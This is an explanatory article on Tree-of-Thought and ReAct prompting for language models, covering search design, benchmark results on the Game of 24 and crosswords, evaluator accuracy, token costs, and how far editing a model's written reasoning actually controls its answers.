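# Tree-of-Thought and ReAct Prompting: How They Work, What They Improve and How Much Control They Give

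## What the two methods are and what they were meant to fix

Tree-of-thoughts and ReAct prompting are two ways of getting a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to work through a problem in written steps. In a tree of thoughts (ToT), the model writes several candidate next steps, an evaluator scores them, and a program continues from the best. In ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", the model alternates written reasoning with actions such as a web search, and each result goes into the text the model reads before it writes the next step. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, October 2022) introduced the loop, and *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, May 2023) introduced the tree. Shunyu Yao of Princeton University is the first author of both papers. Neither method, in its basic form, requires further training of the model.

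### How a language model writes an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text x of n tokens is therefore the product of p(x[i] | x[1], …, x[i−1]) for i from 1 to n. Picking the most likely token every time (greedy decoding) produces nearly the same text on each run, while picking tokens at random according to their probabilities (sampling) produces different texts.

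Text produced this way is written from left to right, with no step for deleting earlier text, so an early mistake stays and every later token depends on it. Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Post-Training*, warn that training a model token by token produces fluent text but can lead to cascading errors, because mistakes aren't corrected during generation.

A prompt, the text that the user supplies, may contain only a question, or it may add a few solved examples for the model to imitate. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the reasoning steps to those examples. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The model is then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model wrongly answered 27 when the example gave only Roger's total. When the example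 also showed the working (2 cans of 3 is 6, and 5 + 6 = 11), the model wrote out its own steps (23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9) and answered correctly.

That written working is called a chain of thought (CoT), a single line of intermediate steps before the answer. With just eight such examples, PaLM 540B, a Google model, set a new best result on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The gains appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, and smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the instruction "Let's think step by step" can also trigger a chain without any examples.

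Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, kept the prompt but sampled 40 chains for each question and returned the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. Self-consistency (CoT-SC) relies on the assumption that different lines of reasoning can lead to the same right answer, while wrong ones tend to lead to different answers. It raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Voting works only when answers can match, as with numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it is unsuitable for essays, which practically never match.

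Best of n avoids that restriction. A program samples n complete answers and keeps the one that a checker or judge scores highest, so the method depends on how accurate that scoring is. Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player must combine four numbers, each exactly once, with the four arithmetic operations to reach 24. The most frequent answer among 100 chains was correct in 9% of games, but at least one of the 100 was correct in 49%. A few lines of code can check an equation and so pick out a correct answer, though most questions people ask a model have no such checker.

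### Where a single chain breaks

The same puzzle shows the trouble with committing early. One solution for 4, 9, 10 and 13 is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). A model that starts with 4 + 9 = 13 is left with 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24, so the rest of its attempt is wasted. GPT-4 with a CoT prompt solved 4% of the hundred fairly hard games that Yao and colleagues tested. Around 60% of its attempts had already failed after the first step, or about three words.

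Something similar happens with facts. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. It is, but GPT-4 answered no and supported this with 13 × 745 = 9677. (The product is 9685.) Across three sets of 500 questions, GPT-4's first token was "yes" or "no" about 96% of the time, so it committed to an answer before doing any working. Yet in a separate session it could identify 87% of the false claims it had made in defence of its wrong answers, an ability the original procedure never used. Asking for step-by-step reasoning first greatly reduced errors, to 10% or less on the prime numbers. But about 95% of the answers that were still wrong contained the same sort of snowballed claim, now within the chain of reasoning.

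Often the false claim has no identifiable source. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that they persisted in the newest models at the time. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked for a date and told to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts. In the ReAct paper, Yao and colleagues read 50 failed CoT answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. They attributed 56% of the failures to hallucinated facts or reasoning.

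*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how error carries from one step to the next with the recursion e(t+1) = J·e(t) + ε. Here e(t) is the error after step t, J is the factor (strictly a matrix) by which the next step shrinks or enlarges it, and ε is any new error that step adds. Old errors fade if J is smaller than 1 and can grow if it is larger. The paper offers the equation as a way of thinking, not a measured result, since a chain of sentences has no obvious numerical error. The equation separates two possible repairs. Checking steps can reduce new error, and returning to an earlier point can stop an old error from growing.

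### A tree and a loop

A tree of thoughts adds the ability to return to an earlier point. A thought is a piece of text, from a few words to a paragraph, that serves as one intermediate step. A state is the problem plus all the thoughts so far on one path. The model proposes several next thoughts from a state, an evaluator scores the results, and an ordinary search program selects which to extend. In the original version, the evaluator is the same model with a different prompt.

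Suppose someone has to cook for six people without an oven. The model proposes lasagne, curry and risotto. The evaluator marks the lasagne as impossible and the program drops it, so the model suggests starters only for the curry and the risotto.

Yao and colleagues took the idea for Tree of Thoughts from Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who from the 1950s on described human problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions. They argued that CoT and self-consistency fall short of this because they never try different continuations partway through a chain, look ahead or backtrack. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) restates the method in the terms of heuristic search. It strictly separates "thought" from "state" because the usual phrase, "intermediate reasoning step", can mean either.

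Jieyi Long of Theta Labs proposed a similar method in the same month, under nearly the same name, in *Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought* (2023). In Long's Sudoku solver, the model fills in a few cells, a checker applies the rules of Sudoku, and a controller returns to an earlier board when the current one breaks a rule or the search has stalled. The main difference is that a program checks the partial solutions, whereas in the other method the language model scores its own. The program never passes an illegal board, and a model can misjudge its own work, but most tasks have no rules to program.

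ReAct is meant to address the invented facts. The model writes a thought and then an action in a fixed format. A program carries out the action and appends the result, called an observation, and the model continues from there. Yao and colleagues explain it with a cook who notices there is no salt and decides to use soy sauce and pepper instead, or who stops to look up how to prepare dough. In the dinner example, the model might write that it needs the nearest grocer's opening hours, run a search, find that the shop is closed on Sundays, and move the shopping to Saturday. With CoT alone, it would have had to produce the hours from its training data and might have made them up.

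Tree-of-Thought brings in no new information, so if the proposing model and the evaluator share a false belief, a false thought can score well. A plain ReAct loop follows one line of reasoning and keeps no alternatives, and the ReAct paper describes a frequent failure in which the model keeps repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. The loop's observations can also be wrong. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the loop "easy to draw and hard to validate", since better reasoning doesn't make a tool's output more accurate.

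### What has changed since

Both methods date from a time when a model wrote a chain of thought mainly because a prompt told it to. A reasoning model has been trained in a way that leads it to write a long one without being told. The best-documented early case is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek. To train the first version, R1-Zero, the developers rewarded correct final answers and the use of tags around the reasoning, but did not constrain the content of the reasoning. During training, the responses grew longer and began to include checks and alternative approaches. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) treats "wait" and "alternatively" as frequent signs that the model is reconsidering what it has written.

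A reasoning model can now do something like branching and backtracking within a single chain, without an outside program running the search. However, its abandoned attempts stay in the context and can still influence what it writes next, whereas ToT's search program leaves rejected branches out of the text the model continues from.

The early-commitment problem also persists, at least in small models. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, cut off a reasoning model after its first step and made it answer immediately. When that early answer was wrong, the accuracy of the full-length answer was 40% lower on average. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, found that the first invalid passage in a failed reasoning chain fell within the first 30% of the text in over 85% of cases. The text after it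 was usually coherent but built on the error. When they restarted the model several times from the last sound passage, more than 20% of the failed chains had at least one continuation that reached the right answer. This supports branching, provided one knows where to branch. These experiments used open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the figures may well differ for the much stronger systems of late 2026.

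ReAct is now largely built into software. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), on agents that control robots, fits the whole control flow into a few lines of code: collect the context, let the model choose a tool call, run it, append the result, and stop when a response contains no tool call. Coding agents run on the same loop. The research agent in *OffSeeker* (2026) still follows the ReAct format explicitly, with separate tags for thinking, tool calls and tool responses. In commercial products, users don't need to write any of this. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* describes how Claude reasons about each tool result before acting on it. Models can also be trained to use tools, and the survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) covers methods that teach them when to call a tool, which one to choose and how to use the result.

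The two methods therefore survive partly as prompts, partly as program structure and partly as trained behaviour. A user can rewrite a prompt and a developer can change the loop, but they can influence trained behaviour only indirectly. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, for example, describes the effort setting as "soft guidance". Claude decides for each request whether to think at all, and a turn without thinking leaves no steps to read.

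### Two meanings of control

Besides improving accuracy, written steps seem to let people see and influence what a model does. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", though they added that the computation behind an answer remained an open question. The ReAct paper went further, claiming that people could "control or correct the agent behavior on the go by thought editing". Whether they can depends on how control is defined.

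Measured control is how much a user's edit to a step moves the output in the intended direction, compared with making no edit. In the simplest case, it is the share of runs that give the intended output with the edit minus the share that give it without the edit. Runs without the edit are needed because sampled outputs vary from run to run, so an answer that changes after an edit might have changed anyway.

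An experiment by Liao and colleagues comes close to such a measurement. They took the conclusion of a correct solution, removed the sentences that gave the answer away, and used the rest as the first step of a new chain. In a second version, they also shifted the correct number by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. This edit cut one model's accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5% and another's from 71.4% to 37.0%. But accuracy treats all wrong answers alike, so these figures don't show how often the model ended on the planted number, which one would need to know to judge control in the intended direction.

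Sense of control is how much control users say they have. It can exceed their measured control, since people may edit a readable chain whether or not the answer depends on it. Cai and colleagues point out that a chain can be fluent and consistent while remaining "causally disconnected from the final answer". Users can also misjudge when the answer is settled. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) tracked how a 7-billion-parameter model ranked the options in multiple-choice questions about images as it reasoned. In 33.8% of its errors, the wrong option ranked first by the midpoint and stayed there. Someone who edits the second half of such a chain may be changing text that no longer affects the answer.

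Users can also have more control than they realize. A user might correct one number in the first step, get the right answer because of it, and put it down to luck. Researchers therefore have to measure actual control by rerunning the model with and without the edit, and perceived control separately by asking people.

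## Building a tree of thoughts

To build a tree of thoughts, a developer must choose how large each thought is, how the model generates candidate thoughts, how the evaluator scores them, and in what order the program searches them. These choices also determine which pieces of text a user could later read and change.

A state s = [x, z[1], …, z[i]] contains the problem x and the thoughts z[1] to z[i] along one path. A generator G(s, k) returns k candidate next thoughts for the state s. An evaluator V(S) returns a score for each state in a set S. T is the number of levels in the tree, and the beam width b is the number of states the program keeps at each level.

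### How large a thought is

Yao and colleagues advise making a thought small enough that the model can write several good and different ones, which rules out a whole book. It should also be large enough that the evaluator can tell whether it helps, and a single token is usually too small for that. They made each thought one word in a crossword and one line of arithmetic in the Game of 24, such as "13 − 9 = 4 (left: 4 4 10)", so three thoughts complete a game of 24.

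With very large or very small thoughts, the method amounts to or resembles a more familiar one. If each thought is a complete answer, the tree has one level and the method is best of n. If each thought is one token, the method is close to beam search, which some programs use to choose a model's tokens.

A program enforces the size of a thought by cutting the model's output at a line break or a preset word, but the model can still put two steps on one line. *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025), a programming walk-through that reproduces the original prompts, prints complete logs of GPT-4 on the puzzle 1, 1, 1, 8. When asked for possible next steps, GPT-4 offered "1 + 1 + 1 = 3 (left: 3 8)", which combines two additions in one step. The shortcut was correct, but it put that branch one level ahead of the others, which the program wasn't built to handle.

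### How the model generates candidates

The builder can generate k thoughts by sending the same prompt k times with random sampling, or by asking for a list of k in one prompt. Yao and colleagues recommend independent samples when thoughts are long, such as paragraphs, because two samples will rarely be the same. They recommend a list when thoughts are short, such as a single equation, because independent samples would often be duplicates.

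The list prompt for the Game of 24 contains one worked example, which gives the numbers 2, 8, 8 and 14 and eight possible next steps, each with the numbers that would be left. The current state's numbers follow the example. The program leaves out the earlier equations because only the remaining numbers determine whether 24 can still be reached. In most other tasks, the generator needs the whole state because a language model has no memory between calls.

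In *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, Guni Sharon of Texas A&M University is less confident about lists. Models trained to be helpful assistants tend to fall back on a few highly probable ideas, so a list often has less variety of meaning than independent samples. In an extreme case from the GPT-4 logs, the model listed eight openings for 1, 1, 1, 8 that led to only three different sets of numbers, although the three 1s make such repetition likely. Sharon describes a third option, which is to deliberately make the samples differ, for example by penalizing phrases that earlier candidates used or by rejecting a candidate whose meaning is too close to another's.

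Whichever option the builder picks, the program can also restrict the candidates. It can give the model a list of legal moves, discard lines it can't parse, limit the length of each line, or check each candidate against the current state. For the Game of 24, the check would only need to confirm that a line uses numbers that are still available and that its arithmetic is right.

### How the evaluator scores states

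Yao and colleagues describe two ways to score states. The evaluator can assign each state its own value, or it can compare several states and vote for the best.

For the Game of 24, GPT-4 rates each state separately. The prompt contains eight example sets of numbers, each followed by a few attempted combinations and a verdict of "sure", "likely" or "impossible". GPT-4 then does the same for the new set three times. The program counts each "sure" as 20, each "likely" as 1 and each "impossible" as 0.001, and adds them up, so scores run from 0.003 to 60. These weights are labelled "ad hoc" in the walk-through's code comments. They give a state with one "sure" and two "impossible" verdicts a score of 20.002, while a state rated "likely" all three times scores only 3.

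A set of numbers labeled "likely" may or may not be able to reach 24. Of the prompt's two examples with that label, 5, 6, 6 can reach it (5 × 6 − 6), but 5, 7, 8 cannot.

Voting suits candidates such as draft story plans, which can be compared even though a score out of ten would mean little. The evaluator sees all the candidates and picks one, repeating this several times, and the program counts the votes. As Sharon points out, a vote only ranks the candidates compared. If a program holds separate votes for the children of two states, it can't use the results to decide which set of children is better.

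### How the program searches

Breadth-first search goes through the tree level by level. It extends every state it has kept, scores all the results together, and keeps the best b.

```
breadth_first(x, T, k, b):
    kept = [x]
    for level = 1 to T:
        candidates = []
        for each state s in kept:
            for each thought z in G(s, k):
                add [s, z] to candidates
        scores = V(candidates)
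        kept = the b candidates with the highest scores
    return the answer written from the best state in kept
```

Depth-first search follows one path until the path is complete or a score falls too low. Then it returns to the previous state and tries the next candidate there.

```
depth_first(s, level):
    if level > T:
        record the answer written from s
        return
    for each thought z in G(s, k), most promising first:
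        if V([s, z]) > threshold:
            depth_first([s, z], level + 1)
```

Only the depth-first version backtracks. The breadth-first version never returns to a state it has dropped, but if one of the states it keeps contains a bad step, it still has b − 1 others to work on. The depth-first version records every answer it reaches, though a developer can make it stop at the first.

### The puzzle 4, 9, 10, 13 by hand

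Suppose the generator proposes, among other openings, 13 − 9 = 4 and 4 + 9 = 13.

The first leaves 4, 4 and 10. From there, 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. A competent evaluator should find this solution quickly and return "sure".

The second leaves 10, 13 and 13, which is a dead end, as working backwards from the last step shows. If the last step uses the 10, the other number must be 14, 34, −14, 2.4, 240 or 5/12 to make 24, but two 13s can make only 26, 0, 169 or 1. If the last step uses a 13, the other number must be 11, 37, −11, 24/13, 312 or 13/24, but a 10 and a 13 can make only 23, 3, −3, 130, 10/13 or 13/10. Neither case has a match, so the evaluator should answer "impossible" and the program should stop exploring this branch.

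A third opening worth following is 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13. Then 13 − 9 = 4 again leaves 4 and 6. This is the first solution with its two subtractions in the other order. A program that compares only the text of the two paths will treat them as different states and may keep both among its b states.

It is better to test a model on this puzzle without the original prompts, because their chain-of-thought examples include a solution to 4, 9, 10, 13, and one of the eight sets in the scoring prompt is 4, 4, 10, labeled "sure".

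The number of calls follows from the settings. Suppose the generator always lists eight thoughts, as in the prompt's example, with b = 5, three levels and three scorings per state. The first level takes one proposal call and produces 8 states. The next two levels each take five calls and produce 40 states. The total is 11 proposal calls and 88 states, which need up to 264 scorings, whereas one chain of thought takes a single call. The model may list more or fewer than eight thoughts, however. In the walk-through's breadth-first run on 1, 1, 1, 8, GPT-4 listed seven openings and often only four steps after that. The program also treated writing out the answer as a fourth level, and made 16 proposal calls and 207 scorings in total.

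### The 2023 result on the Game of 24

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on puzzles 901 to 1,000 from a website that ranks 1,362 puzzles by how long people take to solve them.

| Method | Games solved |
| --- | --- |
| Direct prompting, no written steps | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4% |
| Self-consistency, 100 chains | 9% |
| Tree of thoughts, b = 1 | 45% |
| Tree of thoughts, b = 5 | 74% |

With b = 1, the program keeps only one state per level and has no alternatives to go back to, yet it solved 45% of the games. So 41 of the 70 percentage points between CoT and the full method came from listing several next steps and choosing among them, without any real tree. Keeping five states added the other 29. This fits with how early most CoT attempts failed, since choosing a better first step needs no backtracking. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing, because the ToT runs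 also used a scoring prompt whose examples show the model how to test whether a set of numbers can reach 24.

Revising complete answers worked less well. When GPT-4 wrote an equation, got feedback on whether it was correct, and tried again up to ten times, it solved 27%. Sharon calls this family of methods iterative repair. The model can criticize a solution as a whole, but if the first attempt is badly wrong, small revisions may never correct it.

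A fixed beam spends about the same effort on an easy puzzle as on a hard one. *Plan of Thoughts* (Liu, 2024) replaced it with a search that chooses at each point whether to continue a branch, go back, or generate another next step, favouring branches with good scores. It solved 89.4% of the same kind of puzzle set, most of them in the first ten minutes of a one-hour limit. This doesn't clearly show that the adaptive search is better, because Liu used a newer version of GPT-4 for the judging and GPT-3.5 for the proposals, and expected the original method to reach similar accuracy with a larger b.

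All of these figures are for models from 2023 and early 2024. They measure how much search helped models that solved few of these puzzles with a single chain of thought, and reasoning models have a different baseline.

### The crossword experiment

A tree built from three equations is shallow. To test a deeper one, Yao and colleagues used depth-first search on 20 mini crosswords, each a five-by-five grid with ten clues.

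At each state, the program wrote out the letters already fixed for every open clue. It then asked GPT-4 five times for words to fill in next and how confident it was in them, and tried the most confident suggestion first. Later words couldn't overwrite earlier ones. The evaluator then judged whether any word could still fit each remaining clue. For example, it should answer "impossible" for the clue "to heap" with a pattern such as "tm_s_". If it judged even one clue impossible, the program abandoned the board and went back. After 100 steps, the program stopped and returned the deepest board it had reached.

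| Method | Words correct | Games solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct prompting | 14% | 0% |
| Chain of thought | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree of thoughts | 60% | 20% |
| Tree of thoughts without pruning | 41.5% | 5% |
| Tree of thoughts without backtracking | 20% | 5% |

Both pruning and backtracking therefore seem to matter, and backtracking seems to matter more. But the run without backtracking was also limited to 20 steps and could overwrite words, so some of the drop may come from the shorter search. With 20 games, each game accounts for five percentage points in the last column.

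Pruning helped on average but made the program fail some games, because the evaluator sometimes classified correct words as impossible. Some answers were rare or obsolete. For example, GPT-4 treated "agend", an old form of "agendum", as a misspelling of "agenda". Without pruning, the program found full solutions to four games, three of which the normal search had failed to solve within its 100 steps. It returned only one of the four, because its rule for picking a final board was poor.

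The same rule hurt the normal search. When Yao and colleagues chose the best board the program had visited instead of the deepest, the share of correct words rose to 67.5% and the number of solved games rose from four to seven. So in three games, the program had found the complete solution but returned a different board.

### The same method as heuristic search

That loss comes from confusing how promising a board looks with whether it is finished and correct. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* separates the two into a heuristic, which scores partial solutions, and a goal test, which returns yes or no. It also adds a validator, which rejects partial solutions that break the rules.

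Sharon's example is a toy planning problem with three blocks. At the start, A is on B, B is on C, and C is on the table. The goal is to put C on B. After two moves, A is on the table with B on top of it, and the model generates three continuations.

- Move A onto C. The validator rejects this, since B is on top of A.
- Move C onto B. The goal test, run in a simulator, returns yes.
- Move B to the table. This is legal, but the goal test returns no, and the heuristic estimates that one more move is needed.

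Classical search programs rank states by f = g + h, where g is the cost so far and h is an estimate of the remaining cost. Here the second continuation gets 3 + 0 = 3 and the third gets 3 + 1 = 4, so the program takes the second. If h never overestimates the remaining cost, the A* algorithm is guaranteed to find a lowest-cost solution.

Tree-of-thoughts programs usually don't have that guarantee. Their scores mostly estimate how likely a state is to succeed, so higher scores are better, whereas lower costs are better, and the two can't simply be added. A program can convert a success estimate p into a cost with −log(p), which turns 0.5 into about 0.7 and 0.1 into about 2.3, but that doesn't make the estimate accurate. All the implementations that Sharon surveyed relied on a trained model's estimate of h instead of calculating it from an explicit model of the task, even where code could check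 the final answer exactly.

The goal test also needs care. For the Game of 24, it is a few lines of code. Several of the surveyed mathematics systems, however, judged an answer correct by comparing it with a reference solution. That works for scoring an experiment, but a program searching for an unknown answer has no reference solution.

Sharon also distinguishes three ways of pruning, which produce trees of very different sizes. Keeping the best five states per level gives at most 15 states over three levels. Keeping the best five children of every state gives 5 + 25 + 125 = 155. A score threshold sets no limit on the number of states, and may prune nothing if the evaluator's scores are too high.

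For the order of search, the conference version of Sharon's paper in effect recommends systematic search for shallow problems with many possible steps, and methods that look far ahead for deep ones. In a shallow problem, a program can keep several alternatives and compare them at every level. In a deep one, an early mistake may not show until much later, so it makes sense to follow a path to its end before judging it. Depth-first search does this, as does Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many paths from a state and uses the average results to decide where to look next.

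The revised version is more cautious, calling this a correlation among the surveyed systems without claiming that it is causal. That caution is right, since the survey covers about a dozen combinations of system and task and doesn't compare search orders on the same problem. The revision also describes Levin tree search, which fits neither group. It divides each state's depth by the probability that the model gives to its path, and visits the state with the lowest result first. A state at level 2 with a path probability of 0.5 gets 4, and a state at level 1 with a probability of 0.1 gets 10, so the program visits the deeper one first. The search runs almost straight down when one continuation is much more likely than the others, and level by level when they are about equally likely.

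### How design errors show up in a run

The logs in *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* show each kind of failure on a puzzle that anyone can check. The solution to 1, 1, 1, 8 is (1 + 1 + 1) × 8 = 24.

Branches are duplicates when different equations leave the same numbers. In the breadth-first run with b = 5, GPT-4 proposed 1 × 1 = 1 and 8 / 1 = 8. Both leave 1, 1 and 8, which can't reach 24, and both got the lowest possible score, 0.003. But only two of the seven openings scored higher, so the program filled the other three of its five places with dead states, two of them identical. At the next level, GPT-4 listed the same four steps for each copy. A program can prevent this by sorting the remaining numbers and merging states that match. It can also apply a score threshold, so that it doesn't extend dead states just to fill the beam. Merging is harder with prose,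 and Sharon lists reliably detecting equivalent states as an open problem.

A good state that the program prunes is harder to spot, because it stops appearing in the log. In a depth-first run with a threshold of 3, GPT-4 first proposed 1 + 1 = 2, leaving 1, 2 and 8. This was a correct first step, since (1 + 2) × 8 = 24. But the evaluator answered "likely" twice and "impossible" once, for a score of 2.001, and the program dropped the state. The run recovered only because the sixth candidate was the same addition with the leftover numbers in a different order, and this time it scored 21.001. In two other runs the same state scored 21.001 and 22. Merging duplicates would remove this second chance, so a builder who merges them should use some of the saved calls to score each state more times.

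The evaluator also made the opposite mistake. In the breadth-first run, two branches had only a 6 left, which cannot make 24. Yet one received one "sure" rating, the other received two, and both stayed in the beam. When prompted for next steps from 6, GPT-4 produced lines such as "8 + 6 = 14 (left: 8 14 14)", apparently copying numbers from the example in the prompt. A check that each line uses only available numbers would have caught this.

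A search can also end with no finished candidate. In another depth-first run from the walk-through, the program could look at only two children of each state, a limit deliberately set far too low. The search reached 3 and 8, where GPT-4 proposed 3 + 8, 8 − 3, 8 / 3 and 3 × 8, in that order. The program scored only the first two, so it missed the winning step, 3 × 8, then backtracked all the way to the start and returned nothing. With the limit raised to ten, it found the solution. Sorting the candidates before applying the limit, as the pseudocode above does with "most promising first", could also help.

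Finally, a program can find the answer and fail to return it. The branch that had added all three 1s in one step produced (1 + 1 + 1) × 8 = 24 at the third level, one level early. The program had no goal test, so it passed the finished equation back to the generator as a partial solution, and GPT-4 continued it with nonsense such as "1 + 1 = 2 (left: 1 2)". The run returned a correct equation only because a slower branch completed its own at the fourth level. If the program had checked every new equation in code, it could have stopped one level earlier and avoided five proposal calls and 66 scorings.

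## Deciding whether a tree is worth its cost

Even without wasted calls, a tree of thoughts generates far more text than a single chain, and extra text alone can raise accuracy. A tree is therefore worth building only if it performs better than both many independent attempts by the same model and one longer chain, each given the same token budget as the tree.

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, compared several elaborate prompting methods with self-consistency at equal budgets and found that self-consistency usually matched or beat them. Tree of thoughts was an exception, but only with a strong model. On the Game of 24, GPT-4 did much better with a tree than with self-consistency, which stopped improving early, while the weaker GPT-3.5 did considerably worse with the tree. Yao and colleagues had reported 19% for GPT-3.5 with a tree and 3% with a chain of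 thought, but a single chain uses a small fraction of the computation a tree does.

A fair budget counts the tree's input tokens as well as its output tokens. The price of a run is a × (input tokens) + b × (output tokens), where a and b are the provider's rates. When a program samples 100 chains from one prompt, the provider may charge for that prompt only once. A tree needs a new prompt for nearly every state, and the evaluator needs its own prompts.

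Waiting time is a separate consideration. *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (2025) points out that independent attempts can run in parallel, so the wait grows only modestly with their number. But a breadth-first search must score each level before starting the next.

### What the original experiment cost

Yao and colleagues published their costs for GPT-4 on the Game of 24. The last column below divides the cost per puzzle by the share of puzzles solved.

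| Method | Tokens generated | Cost per puzzle | Solved | Cost per solved puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 1,800 | $0.13 | 33% | $0.39 |
| Best of 100 chains of thought | 6,700 | $0.47 | 49% | $0.96 |
| Tree of thoughts | 5,500 | $0.74 | 74% | $1.00 |

The tree costs no less per solved puzzle than 100 chains, and direct answers are by far the cheapest. Cost per solved puzzle is the right measure for someone who has an endless supply of puzzles and can skip the hard ones. For someone who needs particular puzzles solved, the cost of each additional solution is a better measure. Going from direct answers to 100 chains adds $0.34 per puzzle and solves another 16% of puzzles, or about $2.13 per additional solution. Going from 100 chains to the tree adds $0.27 per puzzle and solves another 25%, or about $1.08 per additional solution.

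Combining methods can be cheaper still. Code can check answers to this puzzle, so a program could try 100 direct answers first and build a tree only for the 67% of puzzles still unsolved. If the tree costs the same on those, the average is $0.13 + 0.67 × $0.74 = $0.63 per puzzle, and the program should solve at least as many puzzles as the tree alone.

The budgets in the table aren't equal, since the tree's $0.74 would buy about 157 chains rather than 100, but the extra 57 chains probably wouldn't close the gap. One chain solved 4% of puzzles on average. If every puzzle had the same 4% chance, 100 chains would solve 98% of them (1 − 0.96^100). They solved 49%, so the successes must cluster on some puzzles while the chance on many others is close to zero.

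Both best-of-100 rows also assume a perfect checker, which most tasks lack.

The tree's published cost also doesn't match its token counts. The first two rows fit prices of about 6 cents per thousand generated tokens and 3 cents per thousand prompt tokens. At those prices, the tree's listed tokens would cost about $0.37, half the published $0.74, and Yao and colleagues don't explain the difference. At $0.37, the tree would cost $0.50 per solved puzzle and clearly beat the chains. However, the paper lists only 1,400 prompt tokens for the tree, which seems far too few for dozens of scoring prompts with eight worked examples each. The error may therefore be in the token count rather than the dollar figure, so the tree's cost advantage remains uncertain.

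For a short creative writing task, the tree cost $0.32 per passage, compared with $0.07 for a chain of thought. Yao and colleagues estimated that a tree could need 5 to 100 times as many generated tokens as a chain, depending on the prompts and the search. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to express the benefit of such techniques as an equivalent increase in training compute. They estimated that the tree costs about 100 times as much to run as ordinary prompting, but found too little data to estimate its benefit.

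### Easy questions leave little to gain

Yao and colleagues also tried a simple tree on 100 questions from GSM8K and 100 from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4 wrote five strategies and voted for the best, then wrote five solutions based on that strategy and voted again.

| Method | GSM8K | StrategyQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct prompting | 51% | 73% |
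| Chain of thought | 86% | 82% |
| Tree of thoughts | 90% | 83% |

Most of the improvement came from writing out steps, which a chain of thought already does. The tree added four correct answers on GSM8K and one on StrategyQA, and either difference could be chance. Even if the tree got four extra questions right and lost none, two equally good methods would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight. Yao and colleagues thought the obstacle on StrategyQA was missing knowledge, which a tree doesn't supply. They recommended trees for tasks where GPT-4 struggled with a chain, or for smaller models on ordinary tasks.

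### Why the evaluator sets a ceiling

A breadth-first tree reaches a solution only if, at every level, the generator writes at least one thought that can still lead to a solution and the evaluator keeps it. If these steps succeed with probabilities g and q at each of T levels, and the levels are independent, the tree succeeds with probability (g × q)^T. Even with a perfect generator, an evaluator with q = 0.9 limits the chance of success to 73% for a three-level tree and 35% for a ten-level tree.

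Asking for more thoughts can raise g but not q, and may lower q by giving the evaluator more bad thoughts to rank. A wider beam raises q but takes more computation. Best of n needs only one good judgement, made at the end, when the evaluator can see complete answers.

To find out which part held back the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues swapped GPT-3.5 in for each role.

| | GPT-4 evaluates | GPT-3.5 evaluates |
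| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 generates | 74% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 generates | 31% | 19% |

The weaker evaluator lowered the success rate by 10 percentage points and the weaker generator lowered it by 43, so generation was the bottleneck in this game. A developer could therefore save money by using a cheaper evaluator.

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, found that tree search needs a much more accurate evaluator on other tasks. They had CodeLlama-13B, an open model for programming, write database queries and short Python programs for GSM8K problems, and compared best of n with a tree search that added one clause or line at a time. To control the evaluator's accuracy, they calculated a true score s for each program and, in a chosen share of cases, gave the search 1 − s instead. Tree search did worse than best of n when the evaluator was 80% accurate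 or less, and began to do better at about 90%.

They also measured how accurate real evaluators were. Each model scored pairs of programs, one correct and one incorrect, and the figures below are the percentage of pairs in which the correct program scored higher. Guessing would give 50%. Spider and Bird are two collections of database questions.

| Evaluator | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
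| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2 | 49.4 | 62.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0 | 64.3 | 72.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, shown the result of running the program | 90.0 | 89.2 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.5 | 76.2 | 93.8 |

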